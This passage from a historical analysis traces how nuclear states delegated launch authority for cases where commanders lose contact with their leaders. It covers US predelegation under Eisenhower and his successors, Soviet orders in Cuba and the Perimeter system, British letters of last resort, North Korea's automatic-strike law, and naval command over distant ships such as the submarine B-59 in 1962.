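The best-known story about the policy comes from Daniel Ellsberg, the former defense analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Around 1960, Ellsberg did research for Admiral Harry Felt, the head of Pacific Command. In remarks that Naked Capitalism (2017) published, he recalled that Felt had passed his nuclear authority to the Seventh Fleet and other commanders, who had passed it down again. By his account, some majors and colonels believed they could use nuclear weapons if they were cut off, and communications in the Pacific failed during "part of every day".

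Ellsberg had told a similar story at a news conference forty years earlier, according to The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977). He said he had learned of the practice by questioning commanders on field trips. One was a major at Kunsan in South Korea, who in 1960 had twelve planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China. Ellsberg said he had also seen an authorization to the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's handwriting.

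Declassified documents released since 1998 confirm part of Ellsberg's account, including his 1977 statement that Eisenhower had delegated nuclear authority and that Kennedy and Johnson had continued the policy. They also make the first step in his chain plausible. According to Lay, the 1957 authorization allowed delegation down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, which would include the commander of the Seventh Fleet, but no further. By December 1958, however, Eisenhower wanted to approve any such delegation himself.

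The rest depends on Ellsberg. His two accounts don't confirm each other because both come from him, and the three sets of orders that the State Department has published do not include Felt's. An authorization down to majors would have gone several ranks below the 1957 limit. The major at Kunsan may also never have received such authority, and may have concluded on his own that he would have it in an emergency. The difference might not have mattered in a crisis, because he had the planes and the bombs either way.

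If Ellsberg was right about the radio failures, the Pacific was a very bad place to give commanders authority that took effect when they lost contact, because they lost contact every day in peacetime. Ellsberg added that communications later improved but "the delegations never changed". If so, the daily outages helped to justify a practice that outlasted them, though again his word is the only evidence.

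### Kennedy keeps the policy

On January 19, 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Eisenhower's aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed Kennedy the book of existing advance authorizations. According to the record that Burr reproduces, they were meant to ensure that the country "could not be caught by surprise".

Within two weeks Bundy was warning Kennedy against them. A subordinate commander who faced substantial Russian military action, he wrote, could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy neither issued new instructions nor revoked the old ones, so Eisenhower's stayed in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises, even while Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons assigned to NATO commands. (The Soviet leadership faced a similar choice about its own commander in Cuba.)

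Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, came to share Bundy's concern. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he told other officials in January 1963 that predelegation was "not in the US interest". He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he wanted only the president to decide on a response. But in March 1964 he and the Joint Chiefs recommended that Johnson approve an updated version, which the documents describe as "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. The record does not show why McNamara agreed to it.

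### Johnson's changes

Johnson approved the updated instructions on March 26, 1964. The policy then became an election issue when Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, spoke publicly about commanders' nuclear authority. Johnson denied that any such authority existed. In a campaign speech that Kos and Gibbons quote, he said that no president could "divest himself of the responsibility for such a decision". Bundy advised him in September to make a statement, in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct his denial.

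Johnson made larger changes in October 1968 to the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. His advisers said at a White House meeting that the existing instructions called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack on the United States. This applied whichever country had attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. The revised version treated the two countries separately, allowed a limited response to a small or accidental attack, and called for a conventional response to a conventional attack. The National Security Archive published the record of the meeting in 2012.

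This seems to conflict with the 1959 orders, which allowed retaliation only against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". Someone may have broadened the orders in the meantime. Or the commander's only practical option may have been to carry out the national war plan, which was much less selective than his orders.

### How long did it last?

Ford's administration reportedly planned to revoke the authority in 1976, which fits Feaver and Geers's account that it existed between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Other scholars say it lasted longer. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, found that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. Kos and Gibbons say that presidents up to Reagan used it in some form and that Clinton reportedly rolled it back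 after the Soviet Union collapsed.

These accounts could all be true if Ford's plan was never carried out, or if it ended some permissions and left others in place. If Ford did revoke the authority, he did so while the danger that had justified it, losing the link to the president, remained. A 1978 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the arrangements for the leadership's survival "critically deficient", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*.

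Under current official policy, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's government could have described its policy in much the same way, because a commander acting under his instructions was using the president's authority. The main Defense Department instruction on controlling nuclear weapons is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any commander still holds advance authority. Burr reports that in 2001 the Pentagon apparently objected to releasing the rest of Eisenhower's instructions because some of the text related to war plans still in effect. Some advance authority may have survived, or the old text may only have contained targets or procedures that later plans kept.

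## How did other nuclear states prepare for a cut-off command?

In 1962 the Soviet Defense Ministry drafted an order much like Eisenhower's for its forces in Cuba, about 6,000 miles from Moscow. Besides the long-range missiles that set off the crisis that October, the Soviet Union secretly sent short-range nuclear weapons to fight off any American invasion. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 warheads: 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 aircraft bombs.

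### The order Malinovsky did not sign

The draft, dated September 8, would have let General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, use these weapons without asking Moscow. According to Kramer (1995), *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, he could do so only if American troops were invading, he had lost contact with Moscow, and all other means of defense had proved insufficient. These conditions were stricter than Eisenhower's instructions, which also let a commander act if there was no time to get a decision.

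The defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed the order. The National Security Archive suggests that he favored it but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had probably not approved it. On the same date, Malinovsky and Zakharov told Pliyev that the Soviet government would decide whether his forces went into combat at all (*Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces*, 1962).

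Malinovsky may have given the permission orally instead. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, presented the draft at a 1992 conference in Havana and said it matched what commanders had heard in Moscow before they left. According to the National Security Archive, many of the commanders later said the same. But Kramer concludes that Pliyev never had the authority. *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Haas, 2023) quotes the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who also doubt that he had it.

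A gap between spoken and written orders would not have been unusual. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) describes one in the submarine force sent to Cuba, which included B-59. An admiral told the captains at the pier that they could use their nuclear torpedoes if attacked, but their sealed orders required instructions from Moscow.

### Tighter control as the danger grew

President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on October 22. That night the Soviet leaders debated whether their troops should use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion. Malinovsky then ordered Pliyev to prepare to fight, but without the missile forces or any nuclear warheads.

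On October 26, Pliyev told Moscow that he had decided to move warheads closer to their missiles. According to Kramer, he also asked for authority to prepare the short-range missiles for launch if the Americans invaded. Moscow refused both. The next day Malinovsky sent Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, the *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962). Malinovsky wrote, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow, and named the cruise missiles, the Lunas and the aircraft.

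The National Security Archive treats this telegram as indirect evidence of an oral permission, because it shows that the leaders were worried about unauthorized use. But Pliyev's request the day before was enough to worry them. The word "confirm" also suggests that a ban already existed, and Kramer reports that Malinovsky had sent one on October 22 and another on October 25. Pliyev's request shows that by October 26 he knew he lacked the authority. It can't show whether he believed he had it in September, because the October 22 ban would have canceled any oral permission. The dispute about September therefore remains open.

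In the model of delegation, a higher chance of attack strengthens the case for giving authority away. The Soviet leaders did the opposite, probably because they and their officers wanted different things. Kramer infers from Khrushchev's messages that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons, whatever happened to Cuba, so a nuclear defense of the island had little value to him. But General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads there, later said that his side was outnumbered ten to one in conventional arms and could have repelled a massive assault only with nuclear weapons.

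The risk of a rash act had also grown. Glaeser (2025) argues that moving units from peacetime routine into the field quickly created serious command problems for both Khrushchev and Kennedy. On October 27 a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane, although their rules allowed them to fire only at attacking planes. Khrushchev wrongly believed that Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had given the order.

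The short-range weapons had no locks, so the ban depended on officers obeying it. Kramer points out that the warheads were stored separately and that Pliyev would have needed the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command. He thinks the safeguards held up well. They were never tested in battle, because the Americans never landed, and Gribkov was less confident about what would have happened in one. If an officer had managed to put a warhead on a missile and find a target, he wrote, "it is hard to believe he would have waited long for approval". The National Security Archive goes further, saying that Soviet troops would in all likelihood have used the weapons in their first salvo.

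Whatever authority Pliyev had could not have deterred an invasion, because US intelligence detected no nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis.

The Soviet leaders briefly planned to leave the short-range warheads in Cuba. In a telegram from about November 5, which the Wilson Center published, Malinovsky told Pliyev to keep them under his command. Khrushchev's envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, proposed training Cubans to take over the weapons. After two weeks of talks with Castro, Mikoyan decided that Moscow could not control its ally, and the last warheads left Cuba on December 1.

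Kramer finds that the crisis left Soviet leaders more determined to keep nuclear decisions in Moscow. They wanted stricter procedures and technical locks, above all for weapons abroad, where an enemy could more easily cut communications. Eisenhower had seen vulnerable communications as a reason to delegate, but the Soviet leaders wanted to make sure that an officer who was cut off could not use nuclear weapons. In Eastern Europe they kept every warhead under Soviet control, even those intended for their allies' missiles.

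### How Perimeter works

Central control left the Soviet Union vulnerable to decapitation, a strike that would prevent its leaders from ordering retaliation. In the late 1960s, a government commission recommended absorbing a nuclear attack and then retaliating with whatever survived. That would work only if an order could still reach the missiles. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the system that followed. Its designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

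Perimeter is, strictly, one of its communication systems, which uses rockets to carry a launch order. The name often refers to the whole arrangement for retaliating after the leaders are dead. Podvig's account of it, which relies heavily on a book by the former Soviet officer Valery Yarynich, has five steps:

1. The early-warning system reports an attack. A duty officer at the General Staff, the military's central headquarters, sets up a conference call with the political and military leaders.
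2. If they agree, the leaders send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command switches it on. It also permits at least one reserve command post to order a launch later, under set conditions.
3. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the leaders are still alive, they decide whether to retaliate.
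4. If nobody hears from them, the reserve post has to establish that nuclear explosions have occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.
5. The reserve post can then issue the launch order. Perimeter's command rockets transmit it directly to the missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

Popular accounts add networks of seismic, light and radiation sensors that detect the explosions. They also often call the system the Dead Hand and describe it as launching by itself once its conditions are met. According to Podvig, Soviet officials did discuss an automatic mode in the 1980s. They would have switched it on in a dangerous period and told the enemy that they had done so. But the idea had too little support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. (Recent proposals to put AI in a retaliation system revive part of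 this idea.)

Someone in the chain of command would therefore still have had to assess the situation. Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had. They might have been free to weigh the evidence and refuse to launch, or they might have had orders to launch as soon as they had confirmed each condition, in which case they would have done little more than check the sensors.

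### An alternative to launching early

A semi-automatic system can reduce the pressure to launch on a warning that may be false. Leaders who expect to die in the first few minutes of an attack have a strong reason to fire before the enemy's missiles land. If they trust a reserve post to retaliate after their deaths, they can send the preliminary command and wait to see whether the warning is real.

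Waiting was especially valuable to the Soviet Union. It had no radars close to the United States, so its warning of an attack would leave little time for a decision. The satellites it added later helped little. In September 1983 they wrongly reported several American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. If he had believed it, the leaders could still have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions, which would not have occurred.

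In the model, requiring explosions as well as silence greatly reduces the expected harm from mistaken launches. The link had a 1 in 10 chance of being down in peacetime. Suppose the sensors also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting explosions, independently of the link. The chance of both faults at once is then 1 in 10,000. Even if the crew launched every time this happened, the expected harm would be only about 0.01 per period, against a gain of 0.40.

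The faults might not be independent, though, because one accidental nuclear explosion over Moscow could be taken as proof of an attack and also kill the leaders. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single explosion, presumably because they would have assumed it was an accident. A bunker crew that had lost contact with Moscow might have found such restraint much harder.

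The preliminary command guards against this as long as leaders send it only in a real emergency. Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it was "not prohibitively high", because the command itself launched nothing. But if a surprise attack killed the leaders before they could send it, the reserve post would have no authority to act.

The Soviet Union never tried to explain these procedures to the United States, and so gave up much of their value as a deterrent. Podvig believes Russia's system still works in basically the same way, though some details may differ. Since 2020, Russia has also reserved the right in its published doctrine to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way.

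### Britain's directive and letters

British officials had less distance to protect them. In 1958, a British *Aide Memoire* described the Royal Air Force's medium bombers, which carried the country's nuclear weapons, as "under the sole control of the United Kingdom Government", but one attack on London could have killed everyone with authority to retaliate.

Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024) quotes a 1961 note in which Admiral Mountbatten, the head of the armed forces, was asked where the prime minister would be in a crisis and whether the government would stay in Whitehall until an attack began. The review that followed assumed that an attack without warning was highly unlikely and that the prime minister would remain in Whitehall until the end. Staying there would probably have made the prime minister one of the first to die.

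*Learning to love the bomb*, an article on British nuclear command up to 1964, is the first outline of Britain's preparations for a cut-off command based on government archives. It reports that the government responded to the threat from Soviet missiles by appointing a deputy prime minister with authority to launch the nuclear forces, setting up an alternative headquarters outside London, and delegating authority to Bomber Command. The deputy and the second headquarters made it less likely that the head of Bomber Command would have to decide alone.

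Bomber Command could retaliate on its own authority only if a Soviet nuclear attack had destroyed the political leadership. This was much narrower than what Eisenhower allowed, because it did not permit a British commander to start a nuclear war.

Britain may have kept something similar for decades. The National Archives' *C-in-C Directives CIWG STC* lists a file on a "supplementary nuclear directive" for the head of Strike Command, Bomber Command's successor, with papers from 1990 to 1994. The government has not released the file. The Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom nuclear weapon command control and communications* describes a different arrangement for battlefield weapons, in which NATO commanders could receive some of the authority to use British bombs once the prime minister had allocated them to NATO.

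Submarines have carried Britain's main nuclear force since 1969. On taking office, each prime minister now writes an identical letter to the captain of every missile submarine, with instructions to follow if command is cut off. The captain keeps the letter in a safe and opens it only if Britain appears to have been destroyed and neither the prime minister nor a chosen deputy can be reached. One of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

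In the letter, the prime minister can reportedly tell the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an ally's forces, or to use his own judgment. Only the last option is full predelegation. If the letter orders retaliation, the prime minister has already decided, and the captain judges only whether the condition has been met. If it forbids retaliation, the weapons stay unused when communication is lost.

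Historians can't confirm any of this in detail from archives, because officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office. The evidence comes instead from politicians, officials and naval officers who have talked about the practice. There is much stronger evidence for the delegation to Bomber Command.

### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea made its plan public in a law from September 2022. If an attack endangers the command system over the nuclear forces, the law says, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The strike would follow a plan decided in advance, and its targets include "the starting point of provocation and the command", according to the longer text that We Are The Mighty quotes.

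The same law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons. That is compatible with an "automatic" strike if Kim makes the decision when he approves the plan, much as a British prime minister does by writing a letter that orders retaliation. But the published wording leaves open who or what would carry out the strike. It could be a machine, or officers with standing orders. Analysts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that delegating authority to lower commanders in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

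The obvious motive is fear of a decapitation strike, and experts said so at the time, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. South Korea and the United States had practiced such strikes in joint exercises, and Kim cited South Korea's plans to strike first. This fear probably explains why North Korea made the threat public.

North Korea's law also allows nuclear use when an attack on the body that commands the nuclear forces is "imminent", according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) argues that the law's threat of automatic retaliation lets Kim keep control while he is alive, without giving enemies a way to disarm the country by killing him.

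North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in September 2023. In April 2024 its state media reported a drill in which rocket units practiced a nuclear counterattack under a command system called "nuclear trigger". North Korea did not explain in either announcement who would act if Kim Jong Un could not.

### Pakistan's battlefield missiles

Pakistan's Nasr missile, first tested in 2011, would be hard to use under central control. It is meant to stop an Indian invasion, and its range of only about 60 kilometers would put crews close to the front, where they could lose contact with their leaders, or lose their launchers, within hours. Some analysts therefore expect Pakistan to delegate authority during a war.

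The claim that Pakistan would let field commanders launch the Nasr missile is an inference from the weapon's range, and Pakistani officials deny it. They say the National Command Authority, a body of civilian and military leaders under the prime minister, would keep control of every nuclear weapon, including the Nasr. They have an obvious reason to reassure foreign governments, but no order giving field commanders authority has become public, so the evidence for delegation is weak.

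### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Trigger | Holder | Scope | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet draft order for Cuba (unsigned) | Invasion, no contact with Moscow, other defenses insufficient | General Pliyev | Short-range weapons in Cuba | Commander decides |
| Perimeter | Preliminary command, then nuclear explosions and loss of the leadership and General Staff | Reserve command post | Surviving strategic missiles | Crew assesses the situation, with unknown freedom to refuse |
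| British directive | Soviet nuclear attack and destruction of the political leadership | Bomber Command | Britain's nuclear bombers | Commander decides |
| British letters | Britain apparently destroyed, no authorized leader in reach | Submarine captain | One submarine's missiles | Captain obeys or decides, depending on the letter |
| North Korean law | Attack that endangers the command system | Not named | Strike plan decided in advance | Unknown |
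| Pakistan's official policy | None published | National Command Authority | All nuclear weapons | Leaders decide |

North Korea's strike is the easiest to trigger by mistake. The Soviet and British arrangements for retaliation require evidence of a nuclear attack, and Pliyev would at least have been able to see an invasion. But a conventional raid on a North Korean headquarters, or perhaps a cyberattack on its communications, could put the command system "in danger." An enemy fighting a limited war might therefore set off the strike without intending to kill Kim.

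## How have navies commanded ships they could not reach?

Before the telegraph, a navy might hear nothing for months from a ship that had sailed over the horizon, so governments put a captain's authority in writing before he left. In secret instructions of July 1768, the British Admiralty ordered James Cook to sail to Tahiti to observe Venus crossing the sun, then south to latitude 40° in search of a continent. It told him to take his officers' advice and do what he judged best for the service in emergencies that nobody in London could foresee.

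### An officer who thought war had begun

Commodore Thomas ap Catesby Jones, who commanded the US Pacific squadron in 1842, had more chances than Cook to start a war. The navy secretary, Abel Upshur, ordered him to protect American ships and citizens, and warned him against hostile acts toward a country at peace with the United States unless American honor and interests needed prompt protection. Jones had to judge for himself whether a country was still at peace.

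In September 1842, off Peru, Jones received a newspaper report and a consul's letter suggesting that Mexico and the United States were going to war over Texas. A British squadron had just left for an unknown destination, and he feared that it meant to seize California, then part of Mexico. He consulted his captains and the American diplomat in Lima, then sailed north. On October 19 he demanded the surrender of Monterey, and the next day his men occupied it without firing a shot. They then found more recent papers showing that the two countries were at peace. Jones handed the town back and apologized.

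The news took about three months to reach Washington. The government disavowed the seizure and Upshur recalled Jones, but nobody court-martialed him for it, and the Navy later gave him the same command. His superiors seem to have accepted that an officer that far away would sometimes guess wrong. In the model of delegation, he made the kind of mistake that *e* measures, but the harm *M* was small because he could return the town.

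### Cable and wireless

By 1898 the Navy Department could start a campaign on the other side of the world by telegram. It cabled Commodore George Dewey at Hong Kong that war with Spain had begun and ordered him to sail for the Philippines. But ships could send and receive telegrams only through a port. After Dewey destroyed the Spanish squadron at Manila on May 1, the Spanish authorities refused him the use of the city's cable, so he cut it. His report went to Hong Kong by ship and reached Washington on May 7.

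Wireless let an admiralty intervene in a distant battle, which it could not have done in the eighteenth century. On July 4, 1942, Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, feared that the German battleship *Tirpitz* was about to attack an Arctic convoy called PQ 17. From London he ordered the escorting cruisers to withdraw and the merchant ships to scatter. The order was a mistake. *Tirpitz* was still at anchor in Norway, and German aircraft and submarines sank 24 of the merchant ships, most of them after they had scattered.

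Twenty years later, officials in Washington followed individual ships during the Cuban missile crisis. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, calls the crisis a watershed because modern communications made central control from Washington possible. But the volume of traffic overloaded the Navy's radio broadcasts, and crucial messages did not reach ships at sea, which weakened central control when leaders most wanted it.

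These cases show that better communication links allowed governments to take decisions back, but not how often they did so. Governments presumably intervened most in the operations they cared about most.

### Why submarines remain hard to reach

Salt water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. The distance over which a signal's strength falls to about 37% is called the skin depth. In meters it is roughly

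503 ÷ √(*σ* × *frequency in hertz*)

where *σ* is the water's conductivity, about 4 siemens per meter in the sea. At 20 kilohertz, the square root of 4 × 20,000 is 283, and 503 ÷ 283 gives 1.8 meters. At 76 hertz, the square root of 304 is 17.4, which gives 29 meters. For ordinary shortwave radio at 10 megahertz, the answer is 8 centimeters.

The loss compounds, because every further skin depth leaves 37% of what remained:

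| Depth | Signal left at 20 kHz | Signal left at 76 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 10 meters | 0.4% | 71% |
| 20 meters | 0.001% | 50% |
| 100 meters | Practically nothing | 3% |

A navy that wants to reach a deep submarine must therefore use very low frequencies, which carry very little information. A 20-kilohertz station can send around 200 bits per second, enough for text but not speech. The US Navy's transmitters in Wisconsin and Michigan, which ran until 2004, operated at 76 hertz, where a single wave is nearly 4,000 kilometers long. Even with many kilometers of antenna cable, they radiated only a few watts, so each symbol had to last a long time to stand out from the noise, and sending three letters took about 15 minutes. A 100-word message of about 3,000 bits would take 15 seconds at 20 kilohertz and more than two days at 76 hertz. The Navy used the 76-hertz transmitters mainly to tell a submarine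 to come up and collect a longer message.

A submarine gives up some safety for a faster link. To receive at 20 kilohertz, it can trail a long wire or a buoy near the surface, which limits its speed and depth. To reply, it normally has to raise an antenna above the water, where radar may detect the mast and direction finders may locate the transmission. In the Second World War, Admiral Karl Dönitz directed German submarines by radio from shore, and the Allies used the submarines' radio reports to find them.

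Silence is normal for a submarine, so in the model's terms *f* is high even in peacetime. The ratio *d/f* is therefore close to 1, and a captain who hears nothing for some hours learns almost nothing about whether a war has begun. Navies reduce the problem by repeating messages at fixed times. The United States also keeps aircraft that can trail a wire several kilometers long and relay a launch order if an attack destroys the stations on land.

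### What B-59 could and couldn't hear

On October 1, 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one torpedo with a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead and a range of 19 kilometers. The boats belonged to a new class, built between 1959 and 1961, but were not designed for tropical water. Captain Valentin Savitsky commanded one of them, B-59, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was also aboard.

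Witnesses disagree about what the captains were allowed to do with the torpedo. Stricker (2023), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the boats, B-4. Ketov recalled Vice-Admiral Rassokha saying they could use it if an attack holed the hull under water, if gunfire holed it on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. According to Ketov, Rassokha then suggested that they use the nuclear weapons first and work out afterward what to do.

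Other accounts describe stricter rules. Drent reports that Aleksandr Mozgovoi, a Russian journalist who interviewed 17 submarine officers, wrote that nuclear use needed a special order from the defense minister. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that on B-130, another of the four boats, the officer guarding the torpedo told the captain that he could not arm it without headquarters' permission. Heitchue's account would reconcile these versions, because in it the looser rules were spoken and the stricter ones were in the sealed orders.

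Rassokha's first two cases predelegated authority to fire, on conditions the crew could check for themselves. No witness reports a hole in B-59's hull, so even under the loosest version of the rules, Savitsky had no authority to fire on October 27 unless Moscow had ordered it.

The submarines had trouble communicating with Moscow. Moscow sent them a broadcast once a day, at midnight Moscow time, or four in the afternoon in the western Atlantic. To receive it, a boat had to come to periscope depth in daylight and put up an antenna. Drent writes that at least one captain asked for a later broadcast and did not get one. Sending was even harder, and B-36, the fourth boat, needed 48 attempts to get one report through. One captain, quoted by Sherwin in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, recalled, "It was like Moscow doesn't exist." The captains had also been ordered to open a continuous channel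 to Moscow, and they took the order as a possible sign that combat was about to start.

The Soviet submariners got most of their news from American radio stations. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, Arkhipov said they knew the situation was tense but learned only after returning home that it had been on the verge of war.

### The signaling charges

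The US Navy devised a signal of four or five small explosive charges to tell the submarines to surface, heading east, and identify themselves. Washington sent the procedure to Moscow. President Kennedy's advisers discussed the charges with him on October 24, and Burr and Blanton quote his brother Robert's note that these minutes were "the time of greatest worry to the President".

It isn't clear that Savitsky knew what the charges meant. The captains said in interviews that they never received the procedure, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Drent says that Savitsky had received it, and cites a book by Peter Huchthausen, a former US naval officer, as evidence that Moscow relayed it on October 25. Both accounts could be partly right if some boats missed that day's broadcast, but Huchthausen's book contains invented dialogue.

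Aircraft from the carrier *Randolph* found B-59 early on October 27. Helicopters and three destroyers joined them, and all three destroyers dropped charges. An officer from one of the destroyers, the *Beale*, told a conference in 2002 that his crew had resented being limited to practice charges. According to a news report republished by the National Security Archive, they packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins in place until the grenades had sunk close to the hull.

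Inside, the batteries were almost flat, the temperature was at least 45°C, and men were fainting from the heat and the carbon dioxide.

### Three accounts of the order

The witnesses place the danger at different moments. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59, places it while the submarine was still submerged. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he says that after an especially strong explosion Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," Savitsky shouted. Orlov says Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface, but does not describe Arkhipov refusing anything.

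Ketov said Savitsky gave the torpedo order after B-59 had surfaced that night. He told Svetlana Savranskaya, a researcher at the National Security Archive, that Savitsky took the American planes and searchlights for an attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the torpedo prepared. A signaling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. But Ketov was on B-4 at the time, so he must have heard this from others.

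Arkhipov was on the conning tower. In his 1997 talk, he described planes passing 20 to 30 meters overhead with searchlights and automatic cannon. The lights blinded the commander, who "physically could not give any orders". When he could see again, it was clear that the shots were going past the boat. Arkhipov said the commander *could* have dived by instinct and would then have believed he was at war. He did not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, or doing anything himself to stop one.

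The National Security Archive (2022) reads this talk as implicit confirmation of the story. That seems to read too much into it, since Arkhipov was angry about the press coverage and was explaining why the boat had not used its weapons. His silence about the order might mean that he was protecting Savitsky, who had died, or that Savitsky never gave it.

Two more officers from B-59 support both halves of the story. Peace News, drawing on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that Viktor Mikhailov and Anatoly Leonenko remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared while the submarine was submerged, then changing his mind. In Leonenko's account, Savitsky gave a second order after surfacing, and the crew closed the torpedo tube doors once Arkhipov had stopped him. Leonenko's account conflicts with Ketov's claim that the order never got through. Leonenko was better placed to know because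 he commanded one of the torpedo units.

The gunfire is uncertain too. Drent points out that the Tracker aircraft said to have strafed the boat's wake carried no machine guns, and their crews' reports mention no firing. A Neptune, another type of plane, may have been responsible. Peace News quotes an American sailor who remembered the Neptune dropping blinding flares for photographs.

All of this comes from memory, most of it recorded decades later. In Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), the historian Sergey Radchenko calls the evidence for Arkhipov's intervention "not particularly convincing". In 2002 the other captains did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order, although Ketov later told the story as true. The report the captains drafted in December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59. Three men from Savitsky's own boat said he gave some order about the torpedo, so he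 probably did, but Arkhipov's part in stopping him is less certain.

### Did three officers have to agree?

In the popular version, Arkhipov saved the world by casting the only vote against firing. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) says the captain could fire only with the consent of all three senior officers on board, though it calls the details controversial. Savranskaya has said that two other officers would have had to confirm the order. Neither cites a document. Arms Control Wonk (2010) says instead that the three officers promised each other to vote if they could not reach Moscow, which would make the vote a private agreement rather than a Soviet rule.

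Orlov mentions consultation but no vote, and Ketov lists the three cases without mentioning anyone's consent. The evidence for a different safeguard is better. A special officer slept beside each torpedo and, according to Stricker, alone carried the keys needed to load it. The torpedo also had to be readied before use. These steps gave Savitsky time to calm down, regardless of Arkhipov's formal powers.

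When Savitsky lost contact, he could not find out whether the war had begun, which was the fact he most needed, though he still had no permission to fire. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, lists unreliable communications among the circumstances that might have led captains to consider using nuclear weapons. Even a leader who forbids a subordinate to act alone has to worry about what the subordinate will believe when communication fails.

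B-59 recharged its batteries and slipped away on October 29. When its crew came home, a vice-admiral told the brigade, "We did not even expect you to come back alive." Some Soviet officers reportedly thought the captains should have used their weapons rather than let the Americans force them to surface. Commodore Jones, by contrast, kept his career after seizing a town by mistake.

Two other Soviet submarines had wider orders. Burr and Blanton report that B-75, which carried two nuclear torpedoes, was to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if the Americans attacked them. B-88 sailed to Pearl Harbor with orders to attack the base if the crisis became a war, so its captain needed a working radio to know whether he had the authority to attack.

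### Why American missile submarines had no coded locks

The United States first fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons in Europe, where an ally or a thief might have seized them. A missile in a submerged submarine was much harder to steal, and launching it required many people to cooperate. The Navy also worried that locks would weaken the guarantee that missiles could always be launched when ordered, because the code would have had to reach the submarine over the same limited communications link as the launch order.

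Crews therefore carried sealed codes, which at least two officers used to check that a launch order was genuine. The codes did not unlock anything, so a crew without an order was still technically able to launch.

After the Cold War, an enemy seemed less likely to destroy every transmitter, and an official review of nuclear safeguards recommended closing this gap. The coded devices that the Defense Department finished installing in 1997 reportedly lock a firing key in a safe, whose combination arrives with the launch order. A crew that is cut off can no longer fire, so the submarines' ability to retaliate now depends on the relay aircraft and the surviving transmitters.

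### Command by negation

Surface fleets can usually communicate by radio, but too much happens at once for one admiral to approve every action, so the US Navy uses command by negation. The admiral puts one officer in charge of air defense, another in charge of hunting submarines, and so on. Each officer announces what he intends to do and does it unless the admiral forbids it. These messages include the standard phrase "unless otherwise directed", which sailors shorten to UNODIR.

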